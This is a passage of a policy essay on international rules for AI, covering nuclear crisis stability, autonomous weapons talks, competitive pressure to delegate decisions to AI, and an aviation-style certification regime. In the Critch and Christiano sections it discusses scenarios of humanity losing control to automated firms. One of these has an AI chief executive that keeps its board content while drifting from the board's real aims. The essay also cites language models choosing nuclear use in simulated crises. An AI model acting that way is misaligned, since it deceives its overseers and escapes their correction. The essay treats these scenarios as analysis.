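AI could also raise the threshold. If it made weapons harder to find, a side might lose 70 by striking first and 80 by suffering an attack, and it would then have to be 88% sure of an attack before it struck. Between two countries with many well-hidden nuclear weapons, the two losses are almost equal and the threshold is close to 100%. A first strike between them would look attractive only if AI greatly weakened retaliation or made leaders believe that it had.

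### How obedient AI could lead to war

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to AGI: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI. The first two don't require misalignment. Some of their reasons for expecting a war involve AI that makes mistakes, for example because an enemy has fooled it, but an obedient system can make mistakes too. It can follow an order to report incoming missiles and still mistake a test launch for an attack.

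AI may shorten the time leaders have to decide how to respond to a nuclear warning. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check the warning and choose a response. Newer missiles, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, use AI-enabled guidance to steer around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later and may have less than ten minutes.

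A government needs those minutes to check whether the warning is true. Suppose a leader in a crisis thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack. The warning system detects 95% of real attacks and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack rises to 51%. If there is time to check a second, independent system of the same quality and it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 6%. Without that time it stays at 51%. That is too low for a leader who would strike only above 60%, but high enough if AI has lowered that threshold to 20%.

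Governments also find it hard to judge a rival's software. They can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments might therefore both expect to win, and one might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. AI Frontiers notes that in the 1950s Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Before 1914, many Europeans wrongly thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. A leader acts on what he believes $S$ to be, so false confidence in AI could be as dangerous as AI that works.

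James Fearon persuasively doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. This applies to fears about whether submarines, mobile launchers and command systems would survive. A government that expects a cyberattack to cut it off from its forces, for example, has a reason to give its orders early.

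Fear of a coming shift in power makes these dangers worse. A state with fewer weapons can still threaten or deter a stronger one. Britain launched 29 large warships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany launched 17, yet the German fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. Today China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads, although the United States has 3,700. AI Frontiers argues that with AI, policymakers instead equate falling behind with losing everything. A government that believes this may see a crisis as its last good chance to fight. Rendall and colleagues are especially worried about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own.

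The evidence for these mechanisms is mostly historical analogy. Nobody knows how much AI would change what states stand to lose in a nuclear crisis, and I wouldn't put a number on the added risk of war.

### Whether AI could calm a crisis

AI might also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could supply better information, help monitor arms control agreements and give advice that isn't distorted by emotion, so that fewer wars start by mistake. They also cite work suggesting that it could make nuclear weapons more likely to survive an attack. In the example, good information lowers $q$ when the rival has no plans to attack, and weapons that are more likely to survive raise the threshold.

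But information about a rival's weapons can serve both purposes. If AI finds the rival's mobile launchers in satellite images and sees that they haven't moved, the estimate of $q$ falls. The generals also learn where to aim, which lowers $S$. Whether the images calm the crisis depends on which effect is larger.

Governments could share information that reassures a rival without sharing information that would help it attack. For example, each could let the other watch its bomber bases while keeping its submarines hidden. But a state can hunt for submarines, break into command networks or fake evidence on its own. AI Frontiers notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online. I think the best reason to doubt that obedient AI will reduce tensions by default is that states need each other's cooperation for reassurance but not for these threats. This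 is also a reason to want some agreed rules.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise on military AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese summary matched. It was the first such step between the two countries, but not a treaty.

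New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it, and Putin said afterwards that their declaration wouldn't force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

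The promise to keep humans in military decisions, which Bessent reported after Trump and Xi met the same day, covers more than nuclear weapons but is less precise. According to China's state news agency, as quoted by Rediff, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", a phrase that can be interpreted in many ways.

AI Frontiers regards promises to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions as symbolic, because no leader would hand over the most important decision of his life. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about using AI for nuclear decisions. In a widely reported experiment at King's College London, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but AI Frontiers doesn't expect leaders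 to let AI make that decision.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the leadership, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The political argument in AI Frontiers is convincing for leaders who expect to be alive when the decision comes, but much less so for a leader who expects to be killed in the first strike.

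Obedient AI would make it more tempting to build a dead hand, a system that retaliates automatically after an attack. A general today might reject one because it could malfunction or disobey. If he were sure it would follow his orders exactly, his main remaining worry would be that it might misread the evidence and retaliate against an attack that never happened.

A binding rule could require every nuclear state to keep a person in charge of launch. Other states couldn't easily check this, since an inspector who understood a command system might learn how to disable it. But a state would gain little by cheating in secret, because an automatic retaliation system deters only enemies who know about it. The rule would also place almost no extra limits on governments that intend to keep control anyway.

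The rule would do little for a president who has six minutes to decide and a single recommendation from an AI. He would formally be in control but might still approve whatever the AI advised. For this reason, AI Frontiers favors limiting the missiles that leave so little time instead. I agree that this would probably do more for crisis stability, but it would be a treaty about missiles, and someone who opposed every international rule on AI could support it.

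### Objections to autonomous weapons that work

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a UN expert group's working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Such weapons don't have to use AI, and many military drones aren't autonomous. According to Mother Jones, many drones in Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, but only some of those drones were even semi-autonomous.

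*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarises several of critics' objections to autonomous weapons. Making the weapons reliable would address some of these objections better than others.

The International Committee of the Red Cross objects that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. Weapons that work as ordered don't attack things their operators told them to leave alone, but the operators still don't know exactly what they will hit, or when. For example, a drone ordered to destroy any tank that enters a valley in the next six hours may strike a tank while a school bus is next to it. The drone would be following its order, and the operator would have had no chance to change his mind.

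The laws of war require an attacker to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage. An obedient machine may still lack the judgment to do this. A weapon that recognised every civilian might be unable to tell whether destroying one truck was worth endangering three of them, especially if the answer depended on a battle plan that had changed since the weapon was launched.

The UN human rights office is also concerned about accountability. This concern is much weaker if weapons obey, because the commander who gave the order can't blame a malfunction. It still applies where several people each gave a reasonable order and nobody foresaw the result.

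Other objections to autonomous weapons apply even if the weapons work as intended. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will get these weapons, and the better the weapons work, the more dangerous they would be in those hands. An obedient weapon would also carry out a massacre that soldiers might have refused to commit. Many people think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, however accurate it is. One can answer that killing people with a shell fired from 20 kilometres away shows them no more respect, so this objection is most persuasive to people who think a human decision matters morally even when it doesn't change who dies.

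Autonomous weapons could also cause an escalation that neither side ordered. Suppose two fleets of drones patrol a disputed strait, each with orders to return fire at once. Even if both fleets followed their orders perfectly, a single stray shot could start a battle that ended before either government heard about it. A rule that required human approval before drones fired on another state's forces would slow such an escalation.

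### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International discussion of these weapons began in 2013, when a UN human rights investigator raised the subject, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls in an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg. It soon moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

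The convention's 128 parties held their review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

The opposition was wider than those three. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, which draws on The Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Some delegates thought existing humanitarian law was enough. China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Diplomats said that Russia dragged out the talks in bad faith and that the American delegation looked for a text everyone could accept.

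The proposed rules weren't very radical. A draft that AFP saw would have launched negotiations on a protocol that mostly restated existing humanitarian law and explored ways to apply it, as Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports. But every decision needed consensus, and some delegations refused even the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. (English-language reports also give the word as "elaborate".)

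An agreement reached early on 21 November gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying a binding treaty was "still open". The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution in October.

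Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the conference that governments can agree on treaties within 15 months. Such a treaty would probably not include the countries that make the most advanced autonomous weapons. It could still stop its members from buying those weapons, and members could refuse to let others use them from bases on their territory. But it would do little for stability between the United States, Russia and China.

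### Cheating, counting and hotlines

Dodge and Hochberg argue that rivals would cheat on any such agreement. They expect American courts and officials to enforce a treaty at home while China's government ignores it. They think China favours arms control for AI because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down. China's openness to a protocol in Geneva fits their account, but China would show the same openness if it sincerely wanted one.

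Their objection is serious for a rule that requires human approval of every attack. A drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting, and investigators may not be able to tell them apart from the wreckage. Cheating could also bring a large advantage, because jamming the radio link disables the drones that need approval but not the others. An army that kept the rule could therefore lose a battle to one that broke it.

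Rules about who may have such weapons are more promising. A ban on supplying them to armed groups would resemble the blinding laser protocol's ban on transfers, and shipments leave records and physical evidence. The leading military powers also have their own reasons to want such a ban. But it wouldn't stop a group from building simple autonomous drones from commercial parts, and Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute says some of these weapons are already easy to make.

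Dodge and Hochberg also object that inspectors can't count AI or see what a model is for. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote this part of their paper.) They are right about models, so a treaty fixing each side's quantity of military AI would be hopeless. But an agreement can expire even when the weapons it limits are easy to count. New START did, though it covered missiles and bombers, which are among the easiest weapons to count.

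States could instead restrict conduct, for instance by promising to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks, since an intruder who only means to spy looks like one preparing a first strike. A government that found foreign code in its network would at least have some evidence that the promise had been broken. But its own spies would want to keep their access to the other side's network, and it might hesitate to reveal what it had found.

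Some people think hotlines and informal restraint are enough. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military communication in a crisis, in addition to their channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such measures are quick and easy to arrange, and they don't need to be binding.

A hotline is most useful for explaining accidents, and controllable AI would cause fewer of them. It is less useful for finding out whether the other side means to attack, because an attacker would deny it just as an innocent rival would. In the alarm example, such a denial leaves the chance of an attack at 51%. To lower it, the suspected state has to offer evidence an attacker couldn't, such as a live view of bombers still on the ground. Governments would have to arrange that access before the crisis, though they could do so without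 a treaty.

Informal restraint may already be enough to keep humans in control of nuclear launch in the United States and China. If AI Frontiers is right about their leaders, a binding rule would hardly change what either country does, so it would fail the third of the five conditions. The rule could matter more for a nuclear state with a small arsenal and good reason to fear a first strike, because that state has the strongest motive to build a dead hand. Such a state isn't bound by a promise between Washington and Beijing, and it may not join a treaty unless the stronger powers also make its weapons less vulnerable.

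## Competitive pressure to hand decisions to obedient AI

A general who builds an automatic retaliation system fears that people would decide too late. Banks, manufacturers and tax offices could face a milder version of the same pressure. If one company's AI makes decisions in minutes and a competitor's managers need a week, the competitor may have to delegate too or lose its customers, even if both would rather have kept their managers. Better alignment wouldn't remove this pressure and would probably increase it, because people delegate more readily to a system that does what they tell it.

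### The delegation game

Suppose two competitors each choose between keeping people in charge of decisions and delegating the decisions to AI. In this invented example, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps people in charge | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps people in charge, A gets 4 by delegating to AI and 3 by not delegating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. A therefore does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both delegate. Each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept people in charge. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The payoff of 4 comes from being faster than a rival, and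 that advantage disappears once both delegate, but both still lose what their people contributed, such as an understanding of the business.

An unenforced promise to keep people in charge wouldn't help, because each side would gain 1 by breaking it. An enforceable limit would help if the expected penalty were larger than that gain, or $aF>1$, where $a$ is the chance of catching a violator and $F$ is the penalty. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty has to be above 4.

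Rivals who compete for years can sometimes manage without a penalty. Suppose each keeps people in charge until the other delegates, and then delegates for good. Whoever breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and 2 in every later period, instead of 3 in every period. If $\delta$ is again the weight on the next period, restraint pays when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;4+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to $\delta\ge 1/2$. Two patient rivals who can see what the other is doing may therefore not need a treaty. Informal restraint is much harder to maintain among fifty rivals, or when nobody can tell from outside who has delegated.

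### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose their influence over society without AI ever seizing power. Governments now depend on citizens to work, pay taxes and staff public offices, which gives governments a reason to represent them. A government that gets its revenue and administration from AI has less reason to represent them. AI would also give governments more influence over culture, making it harder for citizens to organise against them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result would be global and permanent, and could even lead to human extinction.

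David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the co-authors, repeated the argument in an interview that Wilbin posted. He holds that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully follows its operator's goals.

The argument doesn't depend on misaligned AI, if an aligned system is one that does what its developers want, but it doesn't assume that all AI is aligned either. It depends on misaligned institutions. A tax ministry's AI can obey the minister perfectly while the ministry stops serving taxpayers, so this part of the argument is compatible with controllable AI. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the scenario as typically involving mildly misaligned AI too, short of deliberate sabotage. A case for binding rules that doesn't assume alignment is hard can't rely on any part of the danger that depends on such misalignment.

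Controllable AI also makes the worst outcome, in which humanity as a whole loses control, less likely. If every system obeys someone, some people can still order the systems to stop. Humanity would lose control only if all of those people kept declining to give the order, presumably because anyone who gave it alone would fall behind. It seems more likely that a few operators would keep their power while most other people lost theirs. That would still be very bad, but it is closer to the danger of dominance by one state or firm.

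Even if AI replaced human labour, people could own shares in automated companies, or governments could tax the companies and share the money. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of output would be enough to give everyone today's average income, and competition is unlikely to make a country abandon its people to save 1%. It is less certain that the people in power would choose to pay once they no longer needed anyone's labour. That depends on whether elections and courts still constrain them.

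*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. Voters who saw their influence shrinking might interrupt that progress.

### Critch's production web

The researcher Andrew Critch made an earlier argument about competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends towards the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off catches up.

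In Critch's main story, companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from human-run businesses. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but the companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out. He retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and the ending stays the same.

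In a third version, the most directly relevant to international rules, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies about their spending and how it benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to loosen their rules too or lose importance.

As written, the stories don't assume controllable AI. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that training had shaped to produce successful business practices. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the online discussion that this is ordinary misalignment. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate everything and produce as much as it could, but would then give them the proceeds. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had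 to build factories.

Critch answered with a more detailed story. A company's board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

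If AI is controllable, Christiano is right about the ending. A board could tell its AI to stop and pay out the profits, and the AI would do it, so the companies in Critch's story that nobody can shut down aren't controllable. Critch is still right that a board that brings back the meetings on its own will lose ground to its competitors. How much this matters depends on how much ground it loses. If supervision makes a company grow 1% less each year than its rivals, it will be 82% of their size after 20 years. If the difference is 10% a year, it will be 12% of their size.

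Christiano expects the cost of preserving human values to be tiny. In his example, an investor who saves 95% of his income while others save 99% on average loses about half his share of the economy by the time it has grown 10,000-fold. (The loss is only about a third if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved.) Critch nevertheless put the chance that a competitive race of this kind causes human extinction this century at 10% or more. Neither had data on what it costs a company to keep people in charge of highly capable AI.

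### How two banks might delegate lending

A less dramatic example shows what people could lose even when AI always obeys. Suppose two banks in neighbouring countries lend to small manufacturers in both countries. Their loan officers take six days to decide on a loan. Both banks eventually buy an AI and tell it to approve loans that are likely to be repaid.

1. The first bank's AI prepares each file and an officer decides, which takes two days. Customers are pleased. Junior staff, who used to learn the job by preparing files, lose their training.
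2. The AI approves strong applications by itself, and officers review only the refusals. Most customers get an answer within minutes. The second bank loses business and does the same.
3. The first bank drops the reviews because they are now the slowest part. A manufacturer whose accounts look bad because a flood closed her factory can't explain this to anyone with the authority to lend. She and her employees bear the loss, while the bank barely notices one missing customer.
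4. Both banks dismiss their loan officers. The directors still see profits and repayment rates, but nobody on the staff can judge whether the refusals are sensible. If both AIs stop lending to the same industry on the same morning, sound companies may fail, and taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue.
5. The first country's regulator asks for explanations that a person can check, which slows lending down. The bank threatens to move its business across the border, where the rules are looser, and the regulator gives in. The second country then loosens its own rules further to stay ahead, and citizens of both countries lose some legal protection.

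The directors could reverse this by hiring loan officers again, but training them would take years, and a bank that did so alone would lose customers in the meantime.

Most of the losses in steps 3 and 4 fall on people outside the banks. The banks might even prefer that both delegate, because they save on salaries. If so, they aren't trapped in the delegation game, and they would oppose a limit. The purpose of a limit would then be to protect borrowers and taxpayers, which is an ordinary job for financial regulation. The game better describes the two governments in step 5, if both would have preferred to keep strict rules.

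### Whether obedient AI would solve the problem itself

Some of Critch's critics argued that aligned AI advisers would tell leaders where competition was heading. Those leaders wouldn't want to die, and the leading powers are few enough to bargain with each other and strong enough to force a slowdown. This is a good reason to doubt that the race would end in extinction, but it is less reassuring about smaller losses. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades, and their response is still inadequate.

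A warning also doesn't change the payoffs in the delegation game. Each player can know exactly what will happen and still do better by delegating. Advisers could negotiate an agreement and watch for violations, but the result would be the kind of enforceable limit they were supposed to make unnecessary.

The promise of better advice may still be a reason to wait. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup might leave no time to respond, whereas people will see a gradual loss of influence as it happens and will have powerful AI to help them deal with it. This argument is persuasive only while delegation is easy to reverse. By step 4 of the lending example it no longer is, because the people who could have taken over again have left.

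### When delegation is an improvement

The same essay warns that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake". If a court has a five-year backlog, many people waiting for a judgment would prefer a fair decision from an AI tomorrow. Keeping a human judge would then protect the judge's role but leave those people waiting.

Whether competitors need a limit depends on the payoffs, as these invented cases show:

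| Case | Both keep people | Delegating alone | Keeping people alone | Both delegate | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both delegate and regret it |
| AI decides better | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Both delegate and gain |
| People add enough value | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Both keep people |

A limit helps only in the first case. In the second it would leave each competitor worse off by 2, and in the third it would change nothing. The third case is realistic where customers pay for personal attention, or where a company needs someone who can explain its decisions in court. Critch's stories also assume that the more efficient company always wins, but large companies can survive for a long time despite being inefficient, and customers sometimes turn against automation.

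The first two cases look the same from outside because everyone delegates in both. One clue is whether the competitors ask for a common rule. But if the harm falls on other people, an observer can learn little from the competitors' silence.

### Where national law is enough

When competitors operate in the same country, a national law can bind them all and give each the payoff of 3. It can also bind foreign companies that want to sell there. Under the European Union's data protection law, a lender generally can't refuse an individual credit by computer alone. Where an exception applies, the applicant can usually still ask for a person to reconsider. The law also covers foreign companies that offer loans to people in the EU. The case for a treaty on consumer lending therefore mostly fails the third of the five conditions, because countries acting separately can prevent the harm.

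National law is weaker when companies can choose where to make their decisions, or when governments compete by loosening their rules. Taxation offers a precedent. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. If one country taxes a company less, others can collect the difference, so it gains little by undercutting them. Countries put the agreement into effect through their own laws instead of a treaty, and in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main charges. Common rules can therefore weaken competition between governments without a treaty, though a powerful country may still get an exemption.

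### What a binding limit could name

A treaty that simply prohibited "too much delegation" would be useless, because nobody could tell when a state had broken it. It would have to name particular decisions or duties:

| Possible duty | What other states could check | How a state or company could evade it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let a person overturn refusals of loans, benefits or tax appeals | Test applications and the share of refusals overturned | Have reviewers approve whatever the AI decided |
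| Require human directors who are legally responsible for each company | Company registers | Appoint directors who sign without reading |
| Keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI | Staff numbers and practice runs | Prepare only for the practice runs |
| Apply the same oversight rules to companies that threaten to leave | Published laws and exemptions | Keep the law but stop enforcing it |

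The first duty is easy to meet on paper without meaningful review. An official who approves 600 decisions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. A treaty could set a minimum time per case, but this would give up much of the speed that makes AI useful, and the official might not spend the extra time reviewing the case. Inspectors would learn more by submitting cases with deliberate mistakes and seeing whether reviewers caught them. They could test a bank this way, but few governments would let foreign inspectors test their tax offices, since the inspectors might see confidential files.

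A duty to keep trained staff is more promising. Governments and companies could delegate as much as they like to AI and still be able to stop delegating, and compliance is easier to check than the quality of a human decision. The staff would also be useful if the AI broke down. But a country gets most of these benefits by keeping its own staff, whatever its neighbours do. A treaty would add something only where paying for them put a country at a serious disadvantage, and nobody has shown that it would.

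## Reliability and interoperability standards on the aviation model

Countries mostly gain from having the same aviation rules, whereas governments that compete by loosening their rules gain, at least briefly, from being different from their neighbours. A pilot flying from Lagos to London needs controllers in both cities to use the same radio procedures, and neither country would benefit from changing its own. AI agents that trade, sign contracts or run equipment across borders may need common rules for the same reason. Agents that always obeyed their operators would still need them, because they could misunderstand each other or make mistakes.

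### How the Chicago Convention works

In December 1944, governments meeting in Chicago agreed on the basic rules of international civil aviation. Their treaty (FCDO, 1953) came into force in 1947 and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states.

ICAO's Council, a group of elected member states, adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote and publishes them as annexes to the convention, on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigations. A new standard normally takes effect about three months after the Council sends it to the members, unless a majority object. Governments can therefore update the rules without ratifying a new treaty.

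Every aircraft is registered in exactly one state, which certifies that the aircraft is fit to fly and licenses its crew. Other ICAO members must accept these certificates and licences if the requirements behind them meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline that flew to ten countries might have to pass ten sets of tests.

A state may depart from a standard it finds impracticable or disagrees with, but it must tell ICAO, which tells the other states. If an aircraft did not meet a standard when its state certified it, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft needs permission to enter other countries.

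The convention doesn't mention audits, which ICAO added in the 1990s. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the auditors examine governments, not airlines. They check whether a state has adequate laws, licenses people properly and resolves safety problems, and ICAO publishes the results. The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means the government may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft. The response usually includes help. For example, after ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train people.

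### Which parts are binding

The convention's own articles bind its members. A state must accept certificates that qualify, report its departures from the standards, and open an inquiry if a foreign aircraft has a serious accident on its territory. It must let the state where the aircraft is registered send observers, and must give that state the findings. None of the amendments listed as in force in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) changed these duties.

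The standards in the annexes are binding in a weaker sense, because the convention requires a state either to follow them or to announce that it doesn't. The main exception is the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply and no state can substitute its own. The annexes also contain "recommended practices", which states are free to ignore.

The formal penalties are limited. The Council reports violations to the members and settles disputes, subject to appeal. A state in default loses its votes, and if an airline defies a final decision, all members must bar it from their airspace.

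Most of the pressure to meet ICAO's standards comes from countries with large markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration independently assesses whether foreign governments meet them, and it can stop airlines from a country that fails from flying to the United States. China and the European Union have similar policies. ICAO supplies the standards and much of the evidence, but each government decides whether to ban an airline.

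### Why most states have little reason to cheat

Suppose countries A and B must each choose one of two technical standards for aircraft radios. In this invented example, A's payoff comes first:

| | B uses standard 1 | B uses standard 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A uses standard 1 | 5, 4 | 1, 1 |
| A uses standard 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 5 |

This is a coordination game, in which each side does best by matching the other, just as a radio is useless if nobody else can receive its signal. If both use standard 1, A would lose 4 by switching alone and B would lose 3. In the delegation game described earlier, by contrast, each competitor gained 1 by breaking a promise to keep people in charge. Arms control resembles the delegation game, because a secret weapon is most valuable when the rival has disarmed.

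Coordination still involves some conflict, because A prefers standard 1 and B prefers standard 2. Each might hold out, hoping the other gives in. But once they settle on a standard, neither needs inspectors to make the other keep to it.

Safety is less purely a coordination problem than radio is. Pilots notice at once if a government uses the wrong frequency, but a government that stops inspecting engines properly and keeps issuing certificates saves money, and other countries may not notice for years. Suppose that proper inspections cost 2, and that a government caught skipping them loses access to foreign airports, which is worth 4. Cheating then pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. Cheating also puts the government's own passengers at risk, so the real temptation is usually smaller, but it is still the reason ICAO needs audits.

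### What the rules would look like for AI agents

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi uses an AI agent to buy a scanner from a German manufacturer's AI sales agent. A shipping company's agent books the delivery, and another agent runs the cranes at the port of Mombasa. All four obey their operators. But the hospital's and manufacturer's agents might read the delivery date 03/04 as different days, and the crane agent might start unloading before it receives a message that people are still on deck.

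The main parts of the Chicago system have plausible equivalents:

| Aviation | AI agents | What would be harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other states accept a valid certificate | One country tests an agent for a particular job, such as running cranes, and others accept the result | The developer may soon change the model |
| Each aircraft has one state of registration and carries its marks | Each agent carries an identifier that shows who operates it and which country is responsible | Anyone with the software can run copies in several countries |
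| States report departures from standards | States report departures, and companies report serious failures | Companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity |
| The state where an accident happens investigates, with observers from the state of registration | The country where the harm occurs investigates, and the developer's country makes the company hand over its records | The records may contain trade secrets or customers' private data |

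Good incident reports would have to include how often people use each system. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) notes that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so they can't show whether AI became less reliable, more people used it or journalists paid more attention. Aviation authorities avoid much of this problem by comparing the number of accidents and flights.

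### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and his colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would check whether each country regulates civilian AI properly. It would set minimum standards with the help of national regulators and certify countries rather than companies or models. National regulators would do the detailed inspections. Trager and his colleagues prefer this arrangement because foreign inspectors inside a leading laboratory might learn how to build its models.

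They suggest that a certified country should require three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need one for each model trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold that regulators would adjust over time.
- Companies that train such models would need one for themselves, and would have to show that their security was good.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

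Countries without the money or staff to regulate AI could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

Certified countries would refuse imports that contain or depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol used similar trade restrictions. A country might have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments normally have to find the political will to punish a violator, but these laws would make punishment the default unless governments changed them. If a very large market left, however, the others might follow.

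The import rule is the weakest part of the plan. Aircraft are easy to check because they have to land at airports and have their registration painted on the side. But no customs officer could tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a part in a German car. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. The rule seems workable for AI services and for machines that contain an AI agent, but not for everything AI has helped to make.

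The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, includes some of the same ideas in its November 2025 framework. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-led the work on it, also worked on the 2023 proposal. The framework recommends learning from ICAO and its shipping counterpart, the International Maritime Organization, how to set common standards, audit compliance and trace the causes of accidents. It also recommends that the major economies accept each other's test results and certificates for high-risk uses of AI, and that standards bodies regularly review their AI safety standards.

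It would also put the UN at the centre of the system, whereas the 2023 proposal leaves open whether the new organization should belong to the UN. Trager and colleagues doubt that the great powers' interests coincide as closely on AI as on aviation. A government could use its seat on the board to slow a rival's industry or learn its secrets.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Aircraft change slowly enough for certificates to stay accurate. The Chicago Convention exempts any aircraft type whose maker submits it for certification within three years of a new airworthiness standard. A three-year exemption for AI would cover models that people had stopped using before the standard applied to them. The World Internet Conference says that international rules take years to make while AI systems change monthly or even weekly, and concludes that governments can't simply copy existing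 institutions.

One solution is to certify the developer's methods instead of each model. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, recommend emphasising requirements that will stay useful, such as training for developers, and updating the technical ones as AI changes. Certificates then last longer but give a buyer less information, because a company with excellent procedures can still release a bad update. For an agent that runs cranes, a sensible rule would combine approval of the company with a short set of tests repeated after every update.

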